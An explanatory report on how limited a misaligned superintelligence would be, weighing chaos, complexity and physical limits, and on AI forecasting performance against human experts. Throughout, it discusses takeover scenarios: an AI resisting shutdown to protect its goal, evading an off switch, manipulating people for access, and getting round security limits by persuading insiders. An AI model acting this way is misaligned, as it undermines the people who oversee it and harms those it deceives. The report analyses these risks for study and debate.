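# Would a misaligned superintelligence have human-like limits, and how should risk analysis treat the worst case?

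## What the disagreement is about

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) is one whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers and users intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at almost all tasks. Nobody has built one, but researchers argue about what a misaligned superintelligence could do because some of them think it could disempower humanity, meaning that humans would suffer a lasting loss of control over the future, with or without extinction.

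Much of the disagreement is about how limited a superintelligence would be. Some researchers expect even a very advanced AI to run into obstacles much like those that slow down skilled people and well-run organisations. Others expect any limits to lie too far above human ability to protect anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known case for expecting enormous power in *Superintelligence* (2014). Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed it in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book.

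Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same title, required a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, set a stricter standard. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could outthink every individual alive and still miss that standard, so two people arguing about "superintelligence" may mean different kinds of system.

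### Why a very intelligent system could be indifferent to people

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord explained how misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results and penalising others. They either specify what earns the reward or have the system learn it, for instance by watching people. Ord thinks human values are too complex and subtle for either method to capture fully, so the system ends up with a flawed copy of them.

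*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice a flaw in its goals and correct it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This skill doesn't determine what a system's final goal is, so a highly intelligent system could use it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

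Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis because he concedes that the literal one is false. An agent whose goal is to become less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down will never get started. Setting such cases aside, Armstrong argues that a critic must make two strong claims: that for some goal, no efficient real-world system could pursue it, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one that did. But the argument is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't estimate which goals real developers are likely to instill. Armstrong himself treats its practical use as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

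Davis doubts that this is a hard engineering problem. He points out that a machine that can manipulate people must understand what they consider moral, and he finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that a person can come to understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. The reply seems right as far as it goes. Davis has good reason to expect the moral knowledge to be in the machine, and that may well help, but somebody still has to connect that knowledge to the machine's goals.

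A system misaligned in this way is amoral rather than malicious, because what happens to people matters to it only where it affects its goal. Bostrom's stock example, which he repeated in the Oxford University Press interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, is a superintelligence built to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Ord likewise traces the danger to single-minded pursuit of reward rather than to fear or resentment.

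### Limits of knowledge and limits of means

An indifferent system is dangerous only if it can do a great deal, and different kinds of limits might prevent that. Limits of knowledge are bounds on what a system can find out, compute or predict. A card player cannot know the next card in a well-shuffled deck, however good she is. Limits of means are bounds on what a system can bring about, given its access, resources, time and opposition. A plumber may know which pipe is leaking but be unable to fix it because the building is locked.

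Limits also differ in what they apply to. Human-like limits are close to those of skilled people or human organisations. Nobody can read several books in a few seconds, for example, but Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in that much text. Other limits apply to any physical system. A phone call from London to Sydney will always have some delay, because no signal travels faster than light.

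Genewein and colleagues list several human-like limits that an AI could escape as computers improve. It could think faster and hold far more in working memory. Its operators could copy it, memories included, and the copies could pool what they learn. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. They also say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation would still constrain it. Both sides therefore agree that limits exist, but disagree about where they are. Analysts use "headroom" to mean the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Where headroom is small, even a superintelligence would do little better than an expert.

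A task can seem impossible to someone who considers only one method. Bostrom describes a computer that looks for a mathematical proof by trying every combination of steps. With five axioms and one rule of inference, finding a five-line proof means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no supercomputer could do. A machine a million times faster could handle proofs only eight or nine lines longer in the same time. Yet mathematicians regularly write long proofs, because they use the structure of the problem to avoid checking most of the combinations.

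### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In the 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that people dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. In the 2014 book, he added that relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation since our last common ancestor with the great apes led to a great leap in cognitive ability, which let people build up knowledge over generations. If such a modest change led to cities and spacecraft, a much larger one might give AI a comparable advantage over us. The change could be very large, since Bostrom reckons that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one.

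*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, lists the abilities that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts one of these as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The AI would not need to start with all of them, because if it were very good at AI research, it could use that skill to give itself the others. Bostrom also doesn't think the lack of a body would hold it back for long. In the Oxford University Press interview, he suggested that it could manipulate people into acting for it or giving it access to equipment.

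Davis's best objection is that Bostrom looks only at the last step of the evolutionary record. Brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in that last step, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to us to be like that of a human to a mouse. Davis asks, "But what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain is much larger than a mouse's, yet mice get along perfectly well in a world with elephants. Davis is also unimpressed by speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can if its owner waits ten times as long.

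MIRI replied that saving time is the advantage to worry about. A group of AI scientists thinking a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, and about 2,700 years in a day. The gap between an elephant and a mouse is far smaller. MIRI also said that Davis overstates the claim he attacks, because an AI would need only the kind of decisive advantage that humans have over chimpanzees, and humans are far from all-powerful.

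Davis seems to have the better argument on proportionality. One leap in the history of life is not enough to show how much power each further unit of intelligence adds, and it is not even clear that intelligence caused that leap. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* argued that human intelligence has not changed enough in 20,000 years to account for the rise in human capabilities, and credited accumulated culture instead. That weakens the case for raw intelligence as the source of power, but it offers limited reassurance about AI, because an AI trained on human writing would start with much of that culture.

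MIRI acknowledges a gap in its own reply. If a scientific breakthrough depends on a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may hold the AI back more than its thinking speed does, and people would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of the work between a misaligned AI and lasting control consists of thinking, and how much consists of building things, waiting for results and getting past people who resist. Neither Bostrom's history of the human brain nor Davis's elephant example settles that question.

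### Risk and deep uncertainty

It would help to have a trustworthy probability for each answer, as a casino has for each outcome in roulette. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. The gambler wins 35 units with probability 1/37 and loses one unit with probability 36/37, so the average loss is 1/37 of the stake, about 2.7%. The casino can't predict where the next ball will land, but it faces only ordinary risk, because it knows all the outcomes, their odds and what each one costs, and it can check the odds by counting spins.

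Analysts face deep uncertainty about a technology that has never existed, meaning they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Genewein and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of model matters. They multiply recent growth in hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency, and find that effective compute, the computing power available for AI after adjusting for better algorithms, grows roughly tenfold each year, or ten billion times over a decade. If investment stopped growing, they estimate, the remaining trends would still make a fixed AI workload about a million times cheaper to run by the end of the decade. Nobody knows which trends will last, or whether capability would rise steadily or explosively with that much computing power. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth this fast, errors compound until the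 average forecast may be of little use to a decision-maker.

Deep uncertainty does not stop people from offering probabilities. Ord cites a 2016 survey in which half of the leading AI researchers who responded put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Unlike the casino's 2.7%, that figure is not based on repeated trials. Davis observes that Bostrom, a committed Bayesian (roughly, someone who expresses uncertainty as probabilities), never commits to a probability of catastrophe in his book, and Davis has to guess from the tone that Bostrom means at least one half. Under deep uncertainty, informed people can name very different probabilities and have no agreed way to find out, before the event, whose is closer. Choosing under those conditions requires some other decision rule, and this report discusses the rival rules alongside the proposal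 to halt superintelligence.

### What is true and what to assume

The limits a misaligned superintelligence would actually have are a question of fact, and physics, computer science and experiments are all relevant to it. The limits an analyst should assume are a planning question. The answer depends on the facts, but also on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could correct it afterwards and what the precautions cost. A worst-case assumption is a premise for analysis or design that sets an unknown as unfavourably as the evidence or the chosen standard allows. An analyst can adopt one without believing it is true, for reasons covered under the omnipotence test.

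Davis thinks Bostrom has no good grounds for crediting a superintelligence with "virtual omnipotence", but he still wants precautions. He wants conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and nuclear weapons, and he wants any computer with a tendency towards self-preservation to have an off switch that it cannot block. He also says he would not object to rules that halted AI research far short of human intelligence, since something can always go wrong. These positions are consistent with his doubts about omnipotence. Bostrom holds that the danger would deserve the most serious study even at a moderately small probability, so the two agree more about precaution than their disagreement about a superintelligence's power would suggest.

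They also disagree about whether the off switch would work. Davis thinks it is easy to build, because people design the machine and can put the switch where the machine cannot reach it. Bostrom asked his Oxford University Press interviewer whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a small off switch at the back of the neck. The comparison shows that Davis's switch would protect people only if the machine could not find a way round it or talk someone out of using it, and someone planning for the worst case could not take that for granted.

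Precaution would also disrupt more AI research now than it would have in 2014. Davis wrote then that a halt short of human intelligence need not affect AI research at any time in the foreseeable future, so he could accept one and give up almost nothing. Genewein and colleagues now describe human-level AI as a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations. Someone who shares Davis's doubts today would have to weigh the same halt against work already under way.

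## Pinball: what no mind could predict

Some facts about the future are impossible for any mind to predict, however intelligent, and the clearest examples come from chaotic systems. In these systems, a small error in what someone knows about the present grows exponentially, until a detailed forecast is no better than a guess. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculated how fast this happens in a very simple game. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, to show that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do.

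### Why the forecast fails after twelve bounces

Heninger reduces pinball to a ball moving among three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two disks is at least L. The ball never slows down, and the aim is to launch it so that it bounces between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball heads for a disk along a path that passes a distance b to one side of the disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on. Now take a second path, parallel to that one and a tiny distance db further out. A ball on this path hits the disk at an angle that differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ, so the two paths spread apart after the bounce at an angle of 2dθ. They run for at least a distance L before they reach the next disk, and by then the gap between them is at least

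2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L / R) db,

because cos θ is never more than 1. Heninger sets R at 2 cm and L at 5 cm, which makes 2L / R equal to 5. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, and after N bounces an initial error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ.

Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error the width of an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the middle might miss it.

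Better measurement helps surprisingly little. A player who measures the launch a thousand times more precisely gains only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is already 3,125. The same arithmetic gives these figures:

| Error at launch | Roughly the size of | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | The thickness of a sheet of paper | 4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | A virus | 8 |
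| 0.1 nanometres | An atom | 12 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision anyone could achieve, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which an object's velocity becomes less definite the more precisely its position is fixed. That limit seems too strict for a heavy steel ball. For a pinball weighing about 80 grams and moving at one metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a launch roughly ten million times more precise than the width of an atom. But ten million is only about 5¹⁰, so the correction adds ten bounces and the argument still holds. In practice, heat, vibration and flaws in the metal would ruin the forecast much sooner.

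Thinking harder would not help either, because the ball follows simple geometry and Heninger's player already knows all the rules. He accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras or more precisely machined parts might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but it would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

### What chaos rules out

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023), extends the argument to a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability and computing power, restricted only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a system also applies to a weaker one. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the entire future if it knew the position of everything in the universe and the forces at work. Heninger and Johnson reply that this would require perfect measurements, which nobody can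 make. In a chaotic system, approximate measurements give an approximate forecast only for a short time.

Their everyday example is the weather. Computer simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than simply predicting the usual weather for that place and time of year. Forecasters can extend this limit by measuring the atmosphere more precisely. Like the pinball player, though, they gain little from the added precision, because each extra day requires them to divide the initial error again.

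Chaos therefore leaves little headroom above human performance on some tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because almost everyone learns to force a draw as a child. Chess has plenty, and the best computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. Planning the next shot in pinball has very little if the ball will bounce more than a few times, because neither a person nor a machine can do it well.

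Some stories about AI takeover fail this test. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with factories making nanotechnology that can kill everyone. At some point, the plan would depend on the exact behaviour of a chaotic system, and the AI could not know what would happen next.

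Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform people, and that intelligence remains useful even where chaos reduces its value, so they do not conclude that a superintelligence would be roughly as capable as people. Forecasters can also sometimes predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting the details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but records show how often it rains there in June. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably. AI Impacts also doubts that people using narrow AI, meaning tools built for particular jobs, could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

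The argument is more speculative about the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would soon stop matching the original. Heninger and Johnson think this might make people harder to manipulate, since an AI could not test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and then use the one that worked. But they also say that nobody knows how much the chaos in neurons affects what people do. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says it is clearly false that human behaviour is always unpredictable.

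Manipulation may not need that kind of prediction. A fraudster who sends the same email to ten thousand people doesn't need to know who will fall for it. Chaos in the brain is a reason to doubt that an AI could control one particular person precisely for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could find somebody to help it.

### Steering, robust plans and corrections

Heninger goes further than his calculation allows when he says that someone who cannot predict a system cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. His own post for AI Impacts describes professional pinball players who have such a strategy. They can get very high scores by catching the ball on a flipper, hitting it towards a ramp that earns many points and returns it to the flippers, and avoiding the parts of the board where its path is chaotic.

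The players show that a capable agent can choose plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable. Similarly, an engineer who designs a flood wall needs to know how high the river gets in a bad decade, but not the date of the next flood. This works only if the goal can be achieved without predicting the unpredictable. If a couple want to get married outdoors in sunshine on a fixed date next June, every plan they could make depends on that day's weather.

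An agent can also steer a system instead of forecasting it. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, measuring and correcting its path to within 0.1 millimetres. The error would grow to roughly half a millimetre by the next disk, but the player would correct it before it grew further, so the ball could keep bouncing indefinitely. This takes a million times less precision than Heninger's launch, which is accurate to about the width of an atom but still fails after 12 bounces.

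Steering the weather is far harder. AI Impacts notes that people can influence it slightly, for instance by seeding clouds, but that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their inputs every day as new errors grew. They would also need instruments across much of the atmosphere and some way of acting on the readings. Chaos helps a little, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect, but only if someone can measure the system well enough to know which push to give. Steering can get around a limit of knowledge, but it requires tools for measuring and intervening that may not be available.

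An agent that cannot change a system can often change its own course. An ordinary pinball player watches the ball and hits the flipper when it arrives, without working out at launch where it will come down. An AI with faster reactions could do this better. A captain starting a three-week voyage cannot know the weather for the final week, but he can get a new forecast every morning and alter his route. But corrections need time and another chance to act. Heninger's simplified game offers neither, because the player makes the only decision before the first bounce.

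That makes his game a fair model of a plan, like the tone-of-voice plot, that someone must finish in advance and then leave to run. A misaligned AI that kept its access to computers, money and people would be much more like the ordinary player, who can see what happened and try something else. It would have less chance to correct its mistakes if people shut it down after the first visible one. Chaos would therefore hold it back less the longer it could keep watching and acting.

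### Six kinds of limit

Limits other than chaos would also constrain a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit in a table: physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, observation and control, computational complexity, and logic.

Besides the speed of signals, physics limits how much information fits into a given space, how fast a given amount of matter can compute, and how little energy a computer can use. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An attacker who tried every possible 256-bit encryption key would have to test about 10⁷⁷ of them. If each attempt erased a single bit, the search would use more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years.

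Faster computers do not make events in the world happen faster. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years, they may have to wait ten years, unless they find an earlier sign that it works or can simulate the body precisely enough. Genewein and colleagues name weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems where such simulations may not be precise enough. Large simulations also take time, though faster computers shorten them.

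Manipulating matter takes time, energy and materials. An AI might design a power station in an afternoon, but the builders would still have to wait for the concrete to set. Some arrangements of matter are also logically possible but could not be produced by anyone in a finite space with finite energy.

Limits on observation and control cover everything that an agent has not seen or cannot measure exactly. Heninger's pinball is one example, and a letter that burned before anyone copied it is another. No amount of reasoning about the ashes is likely to recover the text, though an AI might make good guesses about the contents from what it knew about the writer.

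Computational complexity concerns problems that a computer could solve in principle but would take far too long to solve in practice. For example, a delivery company may know the distance between every two of a hundred cities and still be unable to check every possible route.

Some tasks are logically impossible even for a computer with unlimited time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and looping forever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no single method can work for every program. A programmer can still prove that some particular programs will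 stop.

There is also a theoretical limit on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of experience. Genewein and colleagues describe it using AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI starts by treating simpler environments as more likely, updates those probabilities as it observes what happens, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent can do better on average across all those environments when simpler ones count for more. Yet even AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to explore. No real computer can run AIXI, so it gives an upper bound but doesn't show how close a real system could come.

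Genewein and colleagues warn that their list rarely settles whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity. For example, physics, complexity theory and logic don't require human cells to wear out on their present schedule, but they don't guarantee that a treatment exists either. Having to run trials in real time would slow them down, but it wouldn't determine whether they succeed.

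The warning applies to confident claims on both sides. The lack of a known law forbidding swarms of nanobots does not show that a superintelligence could certainly build them. Anyone who says that physics will keep us safe has to name the law and show that it blocks the particular harm.

### Hard problems and good approximations

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used complexity to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but claimed that some problems are too hard for even exponential improvement to overcome.

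The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities, illustrates his point. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. If computers doubled in speed every year, someone who checked every route would wait more than four years before being able to handle the extra city in the same time. At 100 cities, the wait for one more would be nearly seven years, because the number of routes grows faster than exponentially.

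As with Bostrom's proof search, better methods avoid checking most combinations. But the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case exactly would also yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence could not find one.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post in an online discussion of AI risk, explains why this result limits an AI less than it seems to. The result is about methods that work on every case, however large or awkward, but a particular case may have a pattern that makes it easy. A rule of thumb may give a good answer most of the time, or the AI may find that it doesn't need to solve the problem at all. Delivery companies already manage without the shortest possible route. When the distances are ordinary ones on a map,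 a fast method can guarantee a route no more than 50% longer than the shortest, and good software usually gets much closer.

Walsh anticipates this reply and accepts that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI researchers often use rules of thumb to solve problems that are intractable in theory. But he says there are limits to how good those rules can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems approximately. He is right if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is usually believed. Suppose the salesman wants to minimize price rather than distance, and prices are arbitrary, so that a direct flight may cost more than a route through three other cities. Then no fast method can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the cheapest price, whether two or a million.

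People disagree about how much such results matter in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, objects that the argument from complexity ignores extra computing resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A chess player can win every game without playing perfectly, just by being somewhat better than the opponent. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay reasonably replied that complexity is a decent guide to how hard a task will be in practice, especially if it measures the difficulty of getting an approximate answer in a typical case.

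Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is*, went further and argued that complexity is a more reliable basis for thinking about AI than intuitions about intelligence, which has no technical definition. Complexity is better defined, but the same hardness results apply to people. If neither an AI nor its human opponents can solve a problem, the problem gives neither side an advantage. Complexity protects people mainly where they have made an attacker solve a hard problem that they don't have to solve themselves. Encryption does this by making a thief search for a key that the message's owner already has.

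Walsh sees no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to the limits of intelligence, and equally little reason to suppose that those limits are far beyond us. Complexity theory can show that a limit exists for a certain class of problems, but it does not measure how far a misaligned AI could surpass people at the tasks that would matter most in a conflict between them.

### Getting round a limit without breaking it

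A limit can hold and still fail to protect anyone, because it applies to a method under certain assumptions, while an agent usually cares about the outcome. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) applies this to computer security. Its author, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects hard limits to constrain even an extremely advanced AI. He thinks such an AI is unlikely to break those limits and more likely to find unexpected ways to make their assumptions false.

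Guessing a long random password is his simplest example of a hard limit. The attacker needs a certain number of guesses on average, and cannot make them faster than the available computers allow. But guessing is only one way to get what the password protects. The owner may have written the password on a note or reused it on another website, or may type it into a convincing fake page. Guessing the 256-bit key would take more energy than the Sun can supply, but an attacker can copy it if someone leaves it on an unlocked laptop.

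Lohn also points out that a thief cannot copy data out of a network faster than its connection allows. Over a 100-megabit-per-second line, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours, even for a superintelligence. But it might need only a few pages of that data, or it might persuade an employee to carry all of it out on a disk.

The same holds for pinball. Heninger's calculation shows that nobody can launch a ball so that it makes fifty planned bounces among the three disks without intervening after the launch. But someone who only wants to keep the ball among the disks could hold it there with a magnet, and someone who only wants a high score could open the cabinet and change the number on the display. Neither goal requires planned bounces, so the calculation, though correct, would not prevent either one.

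Hard limits can still help with safety. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software has certain security properties, and Lohn says that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly. The proofs rely on assumptions, such as that the hardware works properly, so an attacker would target those instead. Lohn thinks this helps defenders, because they can concentrate on the smaller job of protecting the assumptions. He adds that most encryption in use today has no such proof. Experts only believe it is hard to break, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might show that they are wrong.

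## Forecasting and persuasion: have humans reached the ceiling?

The pinball calculation describes a task that leaves almost no room for skill. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan made a bolder claim about forecasting and persuasion, two abilities that matter in most stories of AI takeover. They claimed that skill does help with both, but that the best people have already made most of the possible gains.

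The two computer scientists predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They accept that machines play chess far better than people, but attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real-world tasks. If they are right, a misaligned AI could not foresee events much better than its opponents, or persuade them much more easily than a skilled human could.

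### Irreducible error

Their reason is "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the event itself is partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. One who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

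Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p. Her average score will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Skill can reduce only the second term. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score. If the best human forecasters are usually that close, even a superintelligence could improve on their scores very little.

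The weak point in this argument is that q depends on what the forecaster knows. A newspaper reader may reasonably give a bill a 70% chance of passing, while someone who has spoken to every legislator is nearly certain of the result. An AI that read more, or reasoned better about what it read, could predict some of what looks random to human forecasters. We therefore can't determine from human scores alone how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

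### Does intelligence help less over longer periods?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), Barak and Edelman claim that the advantage of superior intelligence shrinks as plans get longer. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they argue that forecasting errors grow with time until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, as happens with weather forecasts after about ten days. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more valuable than an AI chief executive, and that a misaligned AI with long-term goals would have no great advantage over people who use AI for short-term work.

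Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of men entering the Swedish army. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and a comparison between doctors and executives covers only a narrow range of ability.

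Kaj Sotala took a middle position in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He reviewed research on how human experts think and concluded that prediction has limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human performance.

One finding about human forecasters favours Sotala. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill thus extended the useful range of a forecast fivefold, a much larger gain than the pinball player gets from a more precise launch. It doesn't follow that greater skill would extend it fivefold again, or that anyone could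 forecast events decades away.

### AI forecasters catch up

Until recently, the evidence favored people who expected humans to stay ahead of AI at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, and expert forecasters beat the best language model on it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also ran contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports four consecutive quarters of results. The AI team trailed by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by about 20 in the second quarter of 2025 (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 29).

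The gap then closed quickly. When Metaculus (2026) launched its standing benchmark FutureEval in February, the professionals were still ahead, and the company projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. An unsigned web article, *The forecasting gap, in Brier points*, put the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench that spring at about 0.017. By the formula above, that is the difference between a forecaster who always knows the true odds and one who is off by 13 percentage points on every question. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity, meaning any remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

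On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that hundreds of entrants had forecast, for example, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems finished first, second and fifth.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and warns that success in them does not prove that AI forecasters match human ones. The warning is somewhat more credible because the writer works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts. In a field of hundreds, the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. Hindustan Times also reported that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Luck is an even bigger problem with that story, because newspapers don't report on the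 accounts that lost their whole $35.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, raised a different objection in *Not So Fast*. Many ForecastBench questions concern figures in standard databases, such as share prices and temperatures. The company found that even the questions meant to cover wider events included some about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July would be the warmest on record. Good Judgment has an obvious interest here, but the objection is fair because Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction was about geopolitics. The Metaculus Cup tests geopolitical forecasting somewhat better. For one of its questions, Preseen's system had to interpret election results that Ethiopia had published in Amharic.

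*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Kapoor and Narayanan's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but the results so far do not settle it. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not do much better than the best human forecasters. Parity refutes the view that AI would stay well below those forecasters, but it is also what one would expect if both were close to the same ceiling. The low-ceiling view will look much stronger if AI scores level off over the next year or two, and it will be hard to defend if they keep improving at the recent rate.

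The tests also leave out conditional questions, the kind of forecasting that planning requires most. Someone planning a coup has to know what would happen if the army were offered a pay rise, which is harder than predicting whether there will be a coup this year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they expected it to improve gradually.

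### How much room is left?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be very little room for improvement in forecasting. In the study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% when forecasting sports results and 6% when forecasting film revenues. The simple models might already have been close to the best possible.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches hard to predict. In the sports data, the best forecasts beat always guessing 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals beat that baseline by 0.13. People have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty from geopolitics as the sports results suggest is possible. Alexander puts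 the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at about 70%.

He also tried to estimate where AI's forecasting ability might level off. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He assumed that AI would beat the best humans by as much as some earlier advance had beaten what came before it. To show what the scores mean, he imagined an event that a prediction market gives a 50% chance and that later happens. He then estimated the probability the AI would give it on average.

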